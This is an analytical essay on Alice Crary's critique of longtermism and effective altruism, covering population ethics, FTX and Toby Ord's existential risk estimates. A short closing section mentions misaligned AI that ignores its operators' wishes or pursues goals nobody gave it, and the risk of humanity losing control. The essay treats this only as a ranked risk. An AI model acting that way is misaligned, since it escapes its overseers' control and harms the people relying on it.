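# Alice Crary's "The toxic ideology of longtermism" and the left critique of longtermism

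## Effective altruism, longtermism and their critics before 2023

*The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay by the moral philosopher Alice Crary, appeared in the British journal Radical Philosophy in April 2023. It attacks longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority. Crary argues that longtermism is false as moral theory because its calculations depend on a detached way of judging outcomes that hides injustice from the person judging. She also argues that the movement does harm by diverting attention and money from present suffering while leaving alone the economic arrangements that produce much of it. The essay discusses AI only briefly, as one of the dangers that longtermists rank highest, and Crary made her fuller case about the AI industry later.

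### Crary, the journal and the word "ideology"

Crary teaches at the New School for Social Research in New York. The New School's profile page, *Alice Crary*, lists writing on Wittgenstein, feminism, disability, critical theory and animals. Her work on animals brought her to this subject. In *Letter to a Young Philosopher* (2020), a talk at Oxford, Crary recalled a meeting of animal advocates in Miami that February. Sanctuary managers, vegan educators and others complained about donors who followed effective altruism, the movement from which longtermism grew. Some groups had lost funding, and others, afraid of losing it, had taken on programmes that did not fit their missions. The advocates planned a book of letters addressed to an effective altruist, and Crary based her talk on her own letter. She published an article in Radical Philosophy in 2021 and later edited a volume of critical essays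 with Carol Adams and Lori Gruen. The 2023 essay extends her case against effective altruism to longtermism.

The *About* page of Radical Philosophy describes the journal as one of socialist and feminist philosophy, first published in January 1972. Its founders declared that British philosophy had reached a dead end and promised to investigate "its ideological role within the wider culture". Crary's essay, on what a school of Oxford moral philosophy does for the very rich, fits that purpose.

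Crary uses "ideology" in the sense it has in critical theory, which is narrower than a body of political belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)* (2023) describes critical theory as a family of theories that aim to criticise and transform society by combining moral judgement with empirical study. *Critical theory in the Frankfurt School* (2013) summarises the philosopher Raymond Geuss's view that a critic who calls a doctrine ideological is claiming that it is a delusion, not just that it is nasty. The philosopher Sally Haslanger, discussing an account of racism as ideology, adds that beliefs count as ideology because they function to distort reality and to produce or support injustice.

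So Crary has to show both that longtermism misleads people and that it helps to keep unjust arrangements going. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a false doctrine can be harmless and a true one can happen to suit the rich. This is why, in the notes to *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary faults even a critic she admires, the philosopher Kieran Setiya, for treating longtermism as "a mere set of ideas". She has since widened the charge in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (2026), which calls longtermism the main "ideological instrument" with which AI companies launder their reputations.

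### From effective altruism to longtermism

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that looks for the ways of helping others that do the most good per unit of money or time. It began with two Oxford graduate students, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who had promised to give away most of their future earnings and wanted to know where the money would do the most good. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan described these origins in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, her 2015 review of MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* for the *London Review of Books*. In 2009 the pair founded Giving What We Can, a charity that asks people to pledge at least a tenth of their income. In 2011 MacAskill set up 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice on the same principle.

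The method needs a common unit, and MacAskill borrowed the quality-adjusted life-year from health economics. One unit is a year of life at full health. Srinivasan gives an example. Suppose a year with untreated AIDS is worth 0.5 of a healthy year and a year on antiretroviral drugs is worth 0.9. Drugs that improve five years of a patient's life and add five more then yield (0.4 × 5) + (0.9 × 5), or 6.5 units. If a year of blindness is worth 0.4, curing a blind twenty-year-old who lives to seventy yields more: 0.6 × 50, or 30 units.

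MacAskill also asks what would happen otherwise. A doctor in a poor country might save 300 lives over a career, but another doctor would have saved most of them. A financier who gave $50,000 a year for forty years to a charity that supplies bed nets against malaria could save around 580 people, at MacAskill's estimate of $3,400 a life, and nobody else would have saved them. Effective altruists call this career plan "earning to give".

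The method is based on consequentialism, the view that an action is right if it produces the best outcome. Utilitarianism is the version that measures outcomes by wellbeing. Some effective altruists deny that they need either. Crary acknowledged this in her 2020 talk, and answered that consequentialist ideas shape how the movement's organisations work, which is what she means to criticise. That seems fair as long as her conclusions are only about those organisations, but her criticism is weaker against someone who just wants to give carefully.

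Wellbeing is harder to add up when an action changes who will exist. Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Suppose there are ten billion people, each with a wellbeing of 8 on some scale, and another billion could live at 6 without affecting anyone else. Adding them raises total wellbeing from 80 to 86 billion units and lowers the average from 8 to about 7.8. On a theory that measures each person's wellbeing relative to a critical level, say 7, the addition is a loss because each new person falls one unit short. Many people instead think that adding the extra billion is in itself neither good nor bad, a view philosophers call the intuition of neutrality.

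According to Crary, longtermists differ from other population ethicists in two ways. They reject neutrality, holding that any additional person with a good enough life makes the world better. They also believe that humanity is now at a uniquely dangerous and promising moment. Together, these views imply that human extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone alive, since it would also prevent all the good lives that would have followed.

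Extinction is the clearest example of existential risk, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced for threats that would destroy humanity or permanently cut off its potential. Srinivasan reports the calculation that makes such risks look so important. Bostrom estimates that there could be 10<sup>52</sup> future lives if people settle other star systems and upload minds to computers. If that figure has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point has an expected gain of 10<sup>52</sup> × 10<sup>−2</sup> × 10<sup>−20</sup>, or 10<sup>30</sup> lives, which is more than any programme for people now alive could save. Srinivasan gives the gain as a hundred billion times the value of saving a billion people, which is too low on these numbers, but her point still holds.

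Longtermists differ in how far they follow such sums. Weak longtermism treats improving the long-term future as one moral priority among several, and strong longtermism treats it as the overriding one. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* distinguishes the two in terms of existential risk, and Crary observes in a note that MacAskill defends the weak view in his popular writing and the strong one in a scholarly paper with the philosopher Hilary Greaves. She says that her argument bears on both, but an objection to letting the future outweigh the present does not obviously apply to the weak view. Someone who holds that view could want most of the world's charity spent on malaria and still support a pandemic early-warning system.

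The essay's main targets are two books for general readers, Ord's The Precipice (2020) and MacAskill's What We Owe the Future (2022). Both rank among the greatest dangers engineered pathogens and misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what its makers intend. MacAskill's book became a best-seller, Elon Musk endorsed it, and the New Yorker profiled MacAskill.

### The institutional critique and the standard reply

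The left objected to effective altruism well before longtermism had a name, arguing that the movement neglects the political and economic structures that cause suffering. This objection is known as the institutional critique. Berkey (2017), in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, traces an early version to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Paul Gomberg. Gomberg was criticizing Peter Singer, the utilitarian whose 1972 article compared buying luxuries while others starve to walking past a drowning child.

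The objection reached a wide audience in July 2015, when Boston Review ran a forum on the logic of effective altruism. HistPhil's *In The Boston Review* (2015) lists eleven respondents to an opening essay by Singer, who had praised a former student for choosing Wall Street over a university post so he could give more. The economist Angus Deaton replied that poverty is a political problem and that aid often makes the politics worse by helping undemocratic governments ignore their own people. He told students who wanted to help Africa to go to Washington or London and fight the arms trade and harmful trade deals. Another economist, Daron Acemoglu, worried that charities which take over the work of a state make it harder to build a state that people trust. He added that nobody can measure what a dollar to Amnesty International does, so a movement that favours measurement will tend to overlook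 such organisations. The political theorist Iason Gabriel objected to the goal itself, arguing that whoever seeks the largest total gain in wellbeing will often miss the people who are hardest to reach.

Deaton and Acemoglu think that aid can do political damage, a claim about consequences that an effective altruist could in principle check. Gabriel makes a separate complaint, that the movement is counting the wrong thing.

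Srinivasan, writing later that year, gave the critique its best-known form. She argued that effective altruism has been a conservative movement, which takes the world as given and looks for careful improvements within it, with little to say about trade, debt, imperialism or the exploitation of labour. But she conceded that its principles don't require this, since effective altruists should back anti-capitalist revolution if it would do the most good. Her deeper doubt was about the expected-value calculations. MacAskill had helped an Oxford student decide whether to enter politics by estimating the expected value of her running for Parliament at £8 million. Srinivasan asked how anyone would do the same for a career as a revolutionary, which would mean putting a value and a probability on "an unrecognisably different world". She thought the method adds less to ordinary judgement as problems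 become more political.

Singer, closing the forum, gave what became the standard reply. He granted that randomised trials cannot assess large reforms, and said that effective altruists would work for such reforms whenever the expected value was higher. Where nobody knows the root causes of poverty, or nobody can change them, he argued that treating the symptoms still saves lives and sight, which is "not bad for Band-Aids." Jeff Sebo and Singer defended the movement along the same lines in 2018. Berkey turned the reply into a dilemma for the critics. They must say either that people should support reform when the evidence suggests it will do most good, which effective altruists already accept, or that people should support it even when it will probably achieve little, which is hard to believe. He allowed that effective altruists might end up giving most of their time and money to institutional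 reform. Knowledge at Wharton, which interviewed him about the paper, illustrated the point with an army doctor, who should surely treat the wounded soldier and not merely protest against the war.

The most recent version is Freiman's *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?* (2025), which imagines a lake where hundreds of children are drowning while the town builds a fence around it. One more volunteer would make no difference to the fence but could save several children as a lifeguard, so Freiman concludes that the volunteer should spend every hour as a lifeguard. The example is persuasive because it stipulates that an extra fence-builder is useless, which a political organiser would dispute. The argument is also inconsistent with effective altruists' own practice, since, as Berkey points out, those who fund work on existential risk already accept tiny chances of enormous gains and so ought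 to be open to political long shots on the same terms. Berkey also makes a good point against critics who prefer reform to bed nets. Because reform is slow, they are asking today's poor to wait for the sake of different people in the future, which is close to what Crary holds against longtermists.

The reply defeats the claim that effective altruism rules out political change. It is weaker as a defence of what the movement has done, though even in 2015 the movement did some political work, including on factory farming and immigration reform. Ben Kuhn, in *The Slippery Utilitarian*, understandably called Singer's answer a rhetorical move. If any better strategy automatically becomes the effective altruist's strategy, no evidence about strategy can count against effective altruism, but the principle also gives very little guidance about which reforms to support and leaves Srinivasan's question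 about the revolutionary unanswered.

Crary agreed in 2020 that the replies "hit their mark" against the institutional critique taken alone. By 2023 she was writing that the rejoinder "falls flat", but she had not changed her mind. Her 2020 talk had already combined the institutional critique with an objection about moral knowledge. The resulting composite critique holds that the movement's detached method leaves it unable to recognise structural injustice at all, and the 2023 essay judges the rejoinder inadequate against this stronger charge.

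### The collapse of FTX

The November 2022 bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange and one of the movement's biggest funders, prompted the essay. FTX's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, had known MacAskill since 2012, when Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and MacAskill advised him to earn to give. MacAskill and other longtermists with Oxford ties also advised the company's charitable Future Fund. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* cites Forbes's figures for the fund's commitments to the movement's own institutions: $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, MacAskill's main organisation; $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which he advised; and roughly $7 million for fellowships, prizes and the like at these and other bodies linked to him. These figures total about $36 million in commitments, not necessarily money received. MacAskill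 and four other advisers resigned the day before the bankruptcy filing. Crary also cites a report by the news site Semafor that effective altruists had debated Bankman-Fried's ethics as early as 2018.

In Crary's summary, journalists after the collapse accused longtermists of enriching their movement by flattering its donors' techno-utopian fantasies without asking where the money came from. This is a little unfair to the press, because two months before the collapse Salon (2022) was already calling longtermism an ideology and attacking its "radical and highly dubious philosophical assumptions".

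Crary calls the journalists' criticism "correct as far as it goes" but "desperately incomplete". The journalists treated the movement's closeness to wealth as a moral lapse that better vetting of donors might have prevented, whereas she thinks it follows from the doctrine. In her account, longtermism inherited effective altruism's uncritical attitude to existing political and economic institutions, which made both movements attractive to people who had done well out of those institutions. She therefore calls the suspected fraud "a sideshow to the main event". A longtermist fund with lawful money and honest accounts would, in her view, have the same fault, and to show this she has to find the fault in the moral theory.

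## The argument against longtermist moral reasoning

### The composite critique

Crary worked out the moral theory behind her attack on longtermism two years earlier. *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021) criticizes an assumption that effective altruists share with much of analytic philosophy, that people see most clearly what matters when they step back from their own attachments and circumstances. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called this standpoint the "point of view of the universe", and Singer took over the phrase. The idea of doing "the most good" depends on this standpoint because it lets a donor measure a child's health in Malawi and a hen's comfort in Ohio on one scale and ask where a dollar does more.

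Crary denies that anyone can see values from a neutral standpoint. She draws on women who did philosophy at Oxford during and after the Second World War, including Iris Murdoch, Philippa Foot and Elizabeth Anscombe. As she reads them, moral concepts pick out real patterns in the world, but only people with the right sensitivities can follow those patterns. For example, a stranger to the culture could not work out from a full transcript of a dinner which guest was rude. The host can see it but can also be wrong, so the judgement is objective even though it isn't neutral.

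Crary argues that describing a society accurately also takes moral sensitivity, because the norms people follow in institutions partly make those institutions what they are. She finds support in the philosophy of social science and in feminist, anti-racist and anti-colonial writers, who describe life under "false universals", arrangements that look free and equal only to those who benefit from them. To recognise racism as a structure, someone has to know its history and take seriously what its victims say about it. An observer who has set aside every particular standpoint lacks what this requires. Such structures also last partly by hiding the suffering they cause, so the detached observer may help them last.

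If this is right, better metrics won't help. Sebo and Singer had proposed that effective altruists draw on history and social theory to measure what movements achieve. Crary replies that a movement for social change tries to alter a society's norms, and that its results depend on unpredictable politics rather than simple cause and effect. She also denies that wellbeing is the final test. In her view, the right thing to do is sometimes to help people and sometimes to give them what they are owed. In the second case, she doesn't accept that lower total wellbeing makes the world morally worse.

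Crary distinguishes her objection from a better-known one by the philosopher Bernard Williams, who argued that impartial morality threatens people's integrity by making them give up the projects and relationships central to their lives. Effective altruists dismiss that worry as self-indulgent. Crary argues instead that the detached observer misjudges the situation in the first place.

Crary's practical evidence comes from Animal Charity Evaluators, which rates animal charities using effective altruist principles. Of the nine organisations that held its top two ratings for 2019, at least eight worked on farmed animals, and six of those eight mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming. The evaluator explained that it had more confidence in its estimates of short-term welfare gains than of long-term systems change. Crary attributes this to the method, but poor data about systems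 change would explain it equally well, and in that case the raters would revise their ratings if they got better data. She also concedes that the welfare reforms can reduce suffering and might hasten the end of factory farming.

The argument moves from "injustice is visible only from an engaged standpoint" to "effective altruists cannot see it", and this step is doubtful. Giving everyone's interests equal weight is different from being detached when finding out what is happening to them. Richard Pettigrew makes this point in his *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, the volume that Crary edited with Adams and Gruen. He thinks many effective altruists are attempting a "view from everywhere", in which they feel strangers' suffering as keenly as most people feel that of friends. He also takes an example from two of the contributors. Campaigns for "fake meat" will probably not change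 diets in poor communities of colour in the United States or outside the cities of Brazil, because people there can't afford the products or get to the shops that sell them. An evaluator who didn't know this would miscalculate the campaigns' effects, but could calculate them correctly by the same method after listening to local organisers.

Crary could answer that organisers can give an evaluator more than missing data, and that turning their testimony into a score leaves out their account of having been wronged. That may be true, but her argument needs a worked case in which an evaluator hears everything the organisers have to say and still can't see the injustice, and she doesn't give one. In a review of *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, Weltman counts her chapter among the more precise in the volume, though he warns that students may struggle with its discussion of the norms built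 into social categories.

### The arithmetic of extinction

In 2023 Crary applied the same argument to moral reasoning about people who do not exist yet. An observer who can compare wellbeing across continents can also compare it across a million years, during which a great many people could live.

The calculation she attacks is easiest to follow in the version given by Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He supposes that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. That makes 10<sup>18</sup> years of life, or 10<sup>16</sup> lives of about a hundred years each. He then imagines cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, which is one chance in 100 million:

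10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup>, or 100 million expected lives.

This is his cautious figure, which leaves out space settlement and minds running on computers. It rests on an assumption that he states openly: the value of a life does not depend on when it occurs, or on whether the person already exists. Someone who accepts the intuition of neutrality rejects the second half of that. If only the 8 billion or so people now alive count, the same cut in risk is worth

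8 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup> = 80 expected lives.

The first answer is more than a million times the second. A philanthropist who could instead save a thousand people for certain should do so only if the second answer is right.

Saving 80 people with bed nets would cost $272,000 at MacAskill's figure of $3,400 a life, so a believer in neutrality should still prefer the cut in risk if it costs less than that. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, cites work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that reducing catastrophic risks is likely to be worth the money even if only people alive today count. He adds that many who see no value in extra happy lives still think extra miserable ones are bad, and so have reason to worry about a future full of suffering.

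### Critics who keep more of the framework

Kieran Setiya, whom Crary faults for not being critical enough, accepts neutrality and so takes something like the second answer. In *The New Moral Mathematics* (2022), he supposes that humanity lasts another million years at a tenth of its present numbers, which gives 8 trillion future people. A one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk is then worth 8 million expected lives, and a utilitarian should choose it over saving a million people today. Setiya concludes that if neutrality is right, "the longtermist's mathematics rest on a mistake". He still thinks people may be doing much less than they should about pandemics and nuclear war. He thinks the number of good lives doesn't matter in itself, but he wants people to care about how well future people live.

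Thorstad's series of posts, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that longtermists have inflated the value of reducing that risk. It opens with Bostrom's passage and with cumulative risk, the risk that builds up over the centuries. Preventing extinction this century secures the full billion years only if nothing else ends humanity later. Bostrom reports that estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for this century's total risk are fairly typical. If the risk stayed at 10 per cent in every later century, humanity could expect to last about ten more centuries. At a billion lives per century, that is ten billion lives, and the one-in-100-million cut in risk would be worth about 100 of them. This is close to the answer under neutrality, but it doesn't assume neutrality.

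Longtermists can recover the larger number by assuming that the risk will fall very low once humanity survives its present dangers. Their result therefore depends as much on their claim that the present is a uniquely important time as on their view about extra lives.

In *The Hinge of History*, Singer (2021) doesn't dispute the longtermists' numbers, and he allows that people now alive may be deciding whether their descendants will fill the galaxy. He advises reducing the risk of extinction in ways that also help people now and in the near future. He thinks ending poverty and spreading education are about as likely to reduce that risk as anything else, and are worth doing anyway. Crary reads this as impatience with the longtermists' rejection of neutrality. But Singer never mentions neutrality in the article, and someone could accept his advice while believing that extra lives are enormously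 valuable and doubting that anyone knows how to secure them. He also gives no evidence that fighting poverty reduces extinction risk as well as targeted work would, which one reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought extremely unlikely.

### Why Crary rejects the question

Crary calls the puzzles of population ethics "self-inflicted injuries" and says the right response is to "dissolve not solve them", so she does not side with Setiya, though she might be expected to. Asking whether an extra happy person makes the world better assumes that the world has a value which a detached observer could work out from the wellbeing in it. If no such observer is possible, there is no such value, and 100 million and 80 are both answers to a question that makes no sense. She thinks Singer's proposal fails for the same reason. It removes the special weight on extinction, but it is still effective altruism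 applied to the future, with the same blindness to injustice.

Crary's position is riskier than Setiya's or Thorstad's because her objection, unlike theirs, fails if detached moral reasoning turns out to be respectable. A reader can also accept Setiya's and Thorstad's objections without taking a view on Murdoch.

Chappell thinks the question makes sense and longtermists have the better answer. He argues that if extra happy lives add no value, a future utopia is no better than "a barren, lifeless rock", and a good enough party for the living could make up for humanity ending with them. He recommends a moderate view on which we have strong reasons to care about people who exist and weaker reasons to create more good lives, though the weaker reasons add up when enough lives are at stake. In *Puzzles for everyone* he accuses Setiya of offering a false choice between neutrality and total utilitarianism,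 which counts creating a happy life as equal to improving existing lives by the same amount. Philosophers often object that any view that values extra lives must prefer a vast population with lives barely worth living to a smaller, flourishing one. Chappell replies that the same tradeoff between quantity and quality arises within a single life, where nobody denies that more good years can be better.

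If everyone alive freely agreed to have no children, and nobody minded, most people would still think that something terrible was about to be lost. Calling the question empty doesn't explain why. Crary could reply that the loss is visible from inside human life. Languages, crafts, friendships between generations and struggles for justice would all end, and people who care about those things have reason to want them to continue. She could then care about extinction without ranking worlds, and the reason wouldn't grow in proportion to the number of possible people. But she doesn't make this reply in the essay, where she refers to a "just and livable future" without saying what people owe to those who might live in it. Setiya hints at such an account in his article when he writes, as quoted in City Journal, that morality "rests on our common humanity".

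### Sacrificing people now alive

Crary's most alarming charge is that longtermist reasoning would justify almost any means of avoiding extinction, including steps that led to the suffering and death of millions. She credits Émile Torres, one of the movement's most vocal critics, with stressing this in Aeon in October 2021. Torres had already attacked longtermist priorities that July in Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, asking why Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and of a Cambridge centre for existential risk, did not count climate change as an existential risk when thousands of scientists were warning of "untold suffering". Singer also took up Torres's argument, comparing the danger to what Lenin and Stalin did in the name of Marx's communism, though he said he didn't expect any present longtermist to condone atrocities.

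The charge conflates two kinds of sacrifice: letting a million people die in order to spend the money on reducing extinction risk, and killing a million people to reduce that risk. Setiya observes that a strict utilitarian would have to accept both, other effects aside, but that effective altruists generally practise a "bounded altruism" which respects rights. Chappell likewise says that effective altruism is compatible with moral constraints against harming some people to benefit others. Bostrom calls his own principle of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe "a rule of thumb", and says there are clearly other moral ends. Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), argue that their conclusion about what people ought to do also holds under any plausible non-consequentialist theory.

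Longtermism as such does not license mass killing. Crary admits that some longtermists oppose such measures, but she finds "frighteningly few safeguards" in their reasoning, and she has a point. Most people who accept constraints against harm think that they can be overridden when enough is at stake. Pettigrew says that he might kill one person if it would certainly save a billion. If the future holds 10<sup>16</sup> lives, a longtermist who accepts such exceptions will very often find the stakes high enough, and needs some further reason, such as distrust of small probabilities, to keep to the constraints. Constraints against harm also do not prevent neglect. A longtermist who would never kill anyone may still move money away from malaria, and Bostrom writes that one might argue for ranking the tiniest reduction in existential risk above saving a billion lives. Crary's charge of neglect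 seems to hold against strong longtermists, who would accept the description but deny that it is a fault.

### Systemic change as a bet

Chappell's main reply to the composite critique is a version of Berkey's dilemma. Either a critic's total evidence makes systemic change the better bet, in which case effective altruists should back it too, or the critic has no grounds for preferring it. Chappell allows any kind of evidence, so someone who thinks civil rights activism has greatly improved society could cite that history in favour of similar activism today. He also asks why the harms of racism should be impossible to estimate when effective altruists are willing to estimate the harm of human extinction. He complains that Crary, Gruen and Adams assert that such harms can't be quantified but never explain why.

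Chappell's complaint is fair to the 2022 blog post he quotes, but the 2021 essay offers an explanation, and it gives Crary a way to answer the dilemma. She can say that "a better bet" assumes what she denies, that justice is one more outcome to maximize in expectation. People who demand reparations for a historical wrong are claiming a debt, and a debtor who could do more good with the money elsewhere still owes it. Chappell anticipates something like this and suggests that people could meet their special obligations of justice first and practise effective altruism with what remains. Crary would probably reply that obligations arising from colonialism or from the present economy are too large to leave much over, but she would have to argue for their size.

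The answer works less well for Crary's practical claims. Her claims that effective altruists weaken movements for change and help harmful systems survive are about consequences, so the dilemma fully applies to them. Assessing them requires finding out whether the movements would have achieved more with the money.

Pettigrew, who has himself argued against longtermism, uses expected-value reasoning to challenge longtermists. They recommend slightly raising the extraordinarily small probability of a long and happy future, and revolutionaries recommend the same kind of gamble. Revolutions can go horribly wrong, but a very long future might also be terrible. The choice between them therefore depends on the probabilities. Pettigrew doubts that the evidence determines a single correct set, and he thinks reformers and revolutionaries both hold reasonable ones. He advises gathering more evidence,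 including from the communes and off-grid settlements where activists try out other ways of living, and learning from liberation movements how to imagine futures that differ more from the present.

Crary can use Pettigrew's comparison against longtermists on their own terms, since it shows that they are inconsistent if they fund one kind of long shot and ignore the other, as Berkey had also suggested. But she can't use it as her own reason for supporting radical change, because it treats revolution as an option with an expected value, which she calls "manifestly confused".

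### Whether weak and strong longtermism fall together

Crary claims that her argument applies to both weak and strong longtermism. As far as method goes, this is half right. Someone who gives the future only modest weight, but decides how much by adding up expected wellbeing, makes the mistake she describes, if it is a mistake. But the composite critique doesn't apply to people who arrive at weak longtermism in other ways, for instance from a sense of what they owe their descendants.

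Crary's complaint that the number of future people drowns out present problems depends on how broadly longtermism applies. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (2023), written for the collection *Essays on longtermism* (2025), Greaves and Tarsney distinguish two versions. On the minimal version, a small set of risks threatens the far future, and extra effort against those risks has very great value in a small set of choices. On the expansive version, there are many ways to improve the far future, and they determine the value of people's options in nearly every choice, even after substantial spending on longtermist causes. They say that the standard arguments establish only the minimal version, and they reach no firm conclusion about which version is more plausible.

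The distinction between minimal and expansive longtermism is independent of the one between weak and strong. A minimal longtermist can hold that effects on the far future determine where the next million dollars of philanthropy should go, but have little bearing on a hospital budget or a minimum wage. Crary's objection applies directly to the expansive version. Against the minimal one, she would need to show that even the few choices it covers take too much from people now alive, which depends on how much money is involved and what else it would have done.

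## Climate, AI and billionaire philanthropy in the 2023 essay

### Climate change as the lesser danger

Crary's main practical example is climate change. Ord and MacAskill both ask whether warming could end humanity, conclude that it probably couldn't, and rank it below AI and engineered pathogens. Crary thinks this makes a disaster that would "only" kill billions seem less important, and draws attention away from the people whom warming is already killing or displacing. She also objects to the remedies in the two books, which include low-carbon energy, geoengineering and international agreements to cut emissions, because they all leave the present economy in place. She believes that serious action on climate requires new values and substantial social change.

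Crary cites Ord's ranking in a note but doesn't give his numbers, which are his personal estimates of the chance that each danger will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* discusses the full list, and Ord repeated the main figures in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*.

| Danger | Ord's estimate |
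|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All causes together | 1 in 6 |

Ord explained his reasoning in an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). For AI, he put the chance that humanity will create something more intelligent than itself this century at about 50 per cent, and the chance that it would then lose control of its future at 20 per cent. Multiplying the two gives 10 per cent. For climate change, he could find no mechanism by which warming would kill everyone or permanently end civilisation. He still put the risk at 1 in 1,000, because the change may be faster than any in the Earth's history and scientists may have missed something,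 just as no one thought of nuclear winter until nuclear weapons had existed for almost forty years.

These are guesses, and Ord says each could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three. If he has overestimated the risk from AI and underestimated the risk from climate change by that much, the figures become 1 in 30 and 3 in 1,000, and AI is still about eleven times as dangerous. The forum post describes a factor of three as surprisingly narrow for such a subject, which seems right.

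In the 2024 talk, Ord said that the climate risk had fallen since he wrote the book. Emissions were well below the worst of the standard scenarios, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. A reader pointed out under the forum's copy of *The Precipice Revisited* that the IPCC now also expects worse damage at any given temperature, which could offset some of the fall in risk.

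Ord says that efforts against climate change have kept emissions lower than they would otherwise have been, so ordinary policy has achieved something, though it may not be enough. Crary offers no evidence that it must fail. MacAskill says that solving climate change requires companies like Shell to go out of business, but Crary calls this "empty rhetoric" because he goes on to recommend donations to effective non-profits. The philosopher Rupert Read and a co-author make a fuller case in their review, *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*. They argue that humanity has already crossed six of nine "planetary boundaries", limits within which the Earth's systems are thought to be safe, and that further growth risks the collapse longtermists want to prevent. *Climate Change Longtermism* (2023), a background report for MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, projects that average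 income will rise by several hundred per cent this century despite warming. Crary's objection to the remedies depends largely on who is right about growth, a question she doesn't discuss.

### Thirteen and fifteen degrees

Crary accuses MacAskill of a "chillingly casual" best guess that some human beings would survive fifteen degrees of warming. MacAskill's sentence was about crops, as Émile Torres's fuller quotation shows in a passage reproduced in *Longtermists are an existential risk* (2022). MacAskill wrote that even at fifteen degrees, "the heat would not pass lethal limits for crops in most regions". He was discussing what would happen if people burned all the fossil fuel they could recover. *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, a hostile review in The New Republic, describes that scenario as his worst case, with warming of 7 to 9.5 degrees.

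Crary's paraphrase is inaccurate, but it doesn't make MacAskill sound more complacent than he was, since far more than "some" people might survive if most regions could still grow crops. A better objection to MacAskill's claim is that heat is only one of the things that can ruin a harvest, and "most regions" leaves out a great many people. *Climate change*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation MacAskill founded, says that warming of more than ten degrees would probably destroy agriculture in India and places with similar climates.

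MacAskill is less casual on the page before the fifteen-degree remark. In a passage reproduced in Schliesser (2022), *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, MacAskill says that warming of seven to ten degrees would do enormous harm to poor tropical countries, and calls this "a colossal injustice" because those countries have contributed least to the problem. Crary quotes the phrase in a note, and complains that he treats the injustice as something that may happen later and sets aside what to do about it. But the background report recognises "a clear moral responsibility not to impose this harm", and calls for lower emissions and economic development in poorer countries.

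Crary also quotes Ord on warming of thirteen degrees, and his words are not casual. He foresees "a global calamity of an unprecedented scale", though one that humanity could survive and eventually recover from. In the 2020 interview, Ord gave nine to thirteen degrees as the estimated warming from burning all known fossil fuel reserves. He had looked at models of warming up to about twenty degrees and still found substantial habitable areas. When Wiblin remarked that most people would be dying, Ord agreed that it would be very bad.

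Avital Balwit, replying to Torres in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, observes that calling one crime a genocide and another a murder doesn't imply that murder is acceptable. This is a good answer to the accusation of callousness, but not to Crary's complaint about priorities, because longtermists also use the distinction to decide where money should go.

### What the essay says about AI

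Crary discusses AI only as a competitor with climate change for attention and money. She introduces the danger as AI "unaligned with liberal values", and later refers to "value-divergent" AI, "renegade AI" and a "deviant robot takeover". She mentions that longtermist funders pay for research on misaligned AI, and suggests why they favour the subject. She does not examine any technical arguments about whether the risk is real.

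Crary's phrase "unaligned with liberal values" misdescribes misalignment by making a fear of losing control of a machine sound like a fear about its politics. An AI that faithfully helped a dictator censor the press would be aligned with its user and hostile to liberal values, while one built by committed liberals could still pursue goals that nobody gave it. Ord's own use of "unaligned AI" is not entirely clear. The forum post on his estimates lists five dangers the term might cover, none of which is a failure to be liberal. They include systems that ignore their operators' wishes and systems that obey a malicious operator, and the post's author can't tell which of the five Ord's 1 in 10 estimate includes.

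Crary starts from Ord's view that environmental damage is more likely to contribute to extinction indirectly, through political instability, than to cause it outright. She asks why an indirect threat should be less urgent, and suspects that longtermists rank AI higher because it looks easier to address with the tools they already have. She gives no evidence for this, and Ord has a different answer.

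Ord agrees that indirect dangers count. He calls something a "risk factor" if it raises the chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes, and he measures it by how far the total risk would fall without it. He thinks removing the threat of war between great powers would cut the total by about a tenth, from 1 in 6 to roughly 15 per cent. His very rough guess for climate change is a fall of between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Even the top of that range is a tenth of his figure for AI. So he ranks AI higher because he thinks the danger is larger, not because it is more direct.

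The remedies for AI also don't fit Crary's suspicion very well. In 2024 Ord discussed export controls on chips, national regulation and international agreements, and worried that competition between big technology companies would push AI laboratories into taking more risks. Those are political problems, though Crary could fairly say that Ord still looks for solutions within existing institutions.

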